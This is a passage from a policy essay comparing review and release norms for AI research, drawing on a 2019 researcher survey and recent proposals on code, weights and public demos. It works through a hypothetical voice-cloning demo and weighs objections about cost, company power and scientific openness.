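The best available survey suggests that many researchers would accept some form of review. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of the survey (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

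When asked whether research institutions should review work for possible harm before publishing it, 20% of respondents strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed. The survey question was about review in the sense of a strong norm or policy of having serious discussions about the ethics of publication, so someone could easily agree and still oppose a committee with the power to stop a project.

Among the researchers, 84% thought a general description of the methods must always be public, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Academics and people in industry didn't differ significantly on this. So a team that explains its method but withholds its weights would not break a rule that most researchers considered absolute, although many would still encourage it to share them.

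The survey is now seven years old, and only 17% of the researchers invited took part. They answered while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2. Those who already cared about AI safety were more likely to support review. Researchers' views may have shifted in either direction since then, as models have become more capable and more familiar.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals deal mostly with the code and data that accompany papers, which some conferences now require authors to publish. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) gives the example of USENIX Security, a major computer-security conference, and warns that its checks don't guarantee that the code and data are secure. The code may contain passwords or depend on other software with known flaws, but people may trust it because they trust the conference.

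Conference rules, including the Association for Computational Linguistics' rules for demos, can push researchers to release more. When a team submits a live demo page, the organisers could reasonably ask who is monitoring it and what would make them shut it down.

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviewed 13 collections of prompts that researchers use to test whether AI systems refuse to write malicious code. None had a documented takedown policy or a contact for removal requests. The paper recommends stating a licence from the first release, naming a maintainer, giving an email address for removal requests and considering gated access for the riskiest material. All of these steps would also work for demos. A named maintainer would have helped Scott Shambaugh, for example.

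Researchers already withhold a lot of code, but not always for safety. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks for research. Half of the papers came without the prototype's source code, but only 7% described withholding it as a security measure. In 91% of the papers, researchers protected their own laboratory from accidents, but only 15% offered concrete ways to stop malicious people from using the prototype against others. Teams that published their prototypes acknowledged the danger of misuse more often and proposed more countermeasures. Publishing may make researchers think harder about misuse, or more careful researchers may be more willing to publish.

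Universities and funders can act earlier than a conference, as Stanford's Ethics and Society Review does. For demos, hosting platforms can act at a better time, because a team has to upload something before the public can use it. A platform could ask for a maintainer's name, a short account of known faults and a daily limit before it makes a demo public. It could enforce these rules by switching the page off. Hugging Face used this power to remove GPT-4chan, but the effect was limited because people had already copied the model.

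### One demo under the main proposals

Suppose five university researchers have built a model that can imitate anyone's voice from a 20-second recording. They want to submit a paper, open a page where visitors can upload recordings, and publish the weights. Bystanders are most at risk, because a visitor might copy their voices to deceive their families or employers.

| Proposal | The public page | The weights | Who decides |
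|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's staged release | No rule, but a weaker version could go first | Weaker versions first, the best one months later | The group |
| Partnership on AI, 2021 | Discussion of harms from the start of the project | Possible delay or access for vetted people only | The group, with a conference review of the paper |
| Stanford's review board | Not covered | Approved researchers first | The group, after hearing the board |
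| Partnership on AI, research release | Safety tests, ethics review and monitoring | Licence recommended | The group |
| Partnership on AI, restricted release | Also filters, usage limits and checks on users | Kept private | The group |
| Partnership on AI, open release | No separate rule for the page | Licence and outside testing required | The group |

The group could follow Stanford's proposal and still let anyone clone someone else's voice on the first day. If it copied OpenAI's approach to GPT-2, it might hold back the best weights for nine months while still letting everyone use them through the demo page. If it followed the research-release advice, it would at least test the system and monitor what happened. Partnership on AI lists voice impersonation as an example of an advanced model, so the group couldn't choose the lighter rules for narrow models.

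Only the restricted-release advice would require the group to check users and limit how much they can do, even though those safeguards would help most here. Partnership on AI also asks teams making advanced research releases to disclose that audio is synthetic. The disclosure would help someone who hears a cloned voice only if it stays with the clip when a visitor shares it.

The proposals also differ on timing. Under the 2021 recommendations, the group's leaders would discuss impersonation before anyone trained the model, while Stanford's board would step in only after a model existed and an outsider had asked for it.

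### Cost, power and openness

Many researchers object that such rules would take too much time. Partnership on AI raised this objection to its own recommendations, since authors already struggle to meet conference deadlines and reviewers have too much to read. Stanford's board would add to this work. If 40 researchers applied for access to one model and three reviewers each spent an hour on every application, the reviews would take 120 hours. The developer would spend 40 of those hours, a full working week for someone in a small group.

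Supporters reply that the effort can be proportional to the risk. This answers the objection quite well for simple requirements, such as a contact address or a daily limit, which take almost no effort. It is less convincing for staged release on OpenAI's scale, which involved four partner organisations and extensively negotiated legal agreements. Few university groups could manage that, so a rule requiring it would mostly leave such releases to companies.

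Release rules could give large companies more power. Partnership on AI consulted people from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI when it wrote its 2023 guidance, and companies of that size can comply with rules that would overwhelm a university group. They can also present commercial secrecy as caution. Partnership on AI conceded in 2021 that it is hard to tell a developer with a real safety concern from one protecting its technology.

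The consultation also included the Alan Turing Institute, a security centre at Berkeley and other organisations outside industry. Liang and colleagues wanted their board to include academics and civil society, because the public wouldn't trust a board that developers dominated. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, researchers gave independent scientific associations an average trust rating above 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, higher than they gave any technology company. They might therefore accept rules from a conference or scholarly society more readily than rules from the companies they compete with.

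The objection about openness is harder to answer, because other researchers can't fully check a result if they can't examine the model, and a restriction meant to stop malicious users also stops people who would have found the model's faults. Partnership on AI also worried that researchers might avoid fundamental work if they felt pressure to show a clear social benefit. Giving approved researchers the weights while the public gets a limited demo would preserve much of the scientific value, but someone has to decide who counts as a researcher, and an independent student without a university email address could easily be denied access.

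Others doubt that restrictions achieve anything, because they expect another team to build the same model soon. GPT-2 gives this argument some support. The argument is weaker against limits on a demo, since a team that keeps its weights private can control how many people use the demo, at least until someone builds an equivalent.
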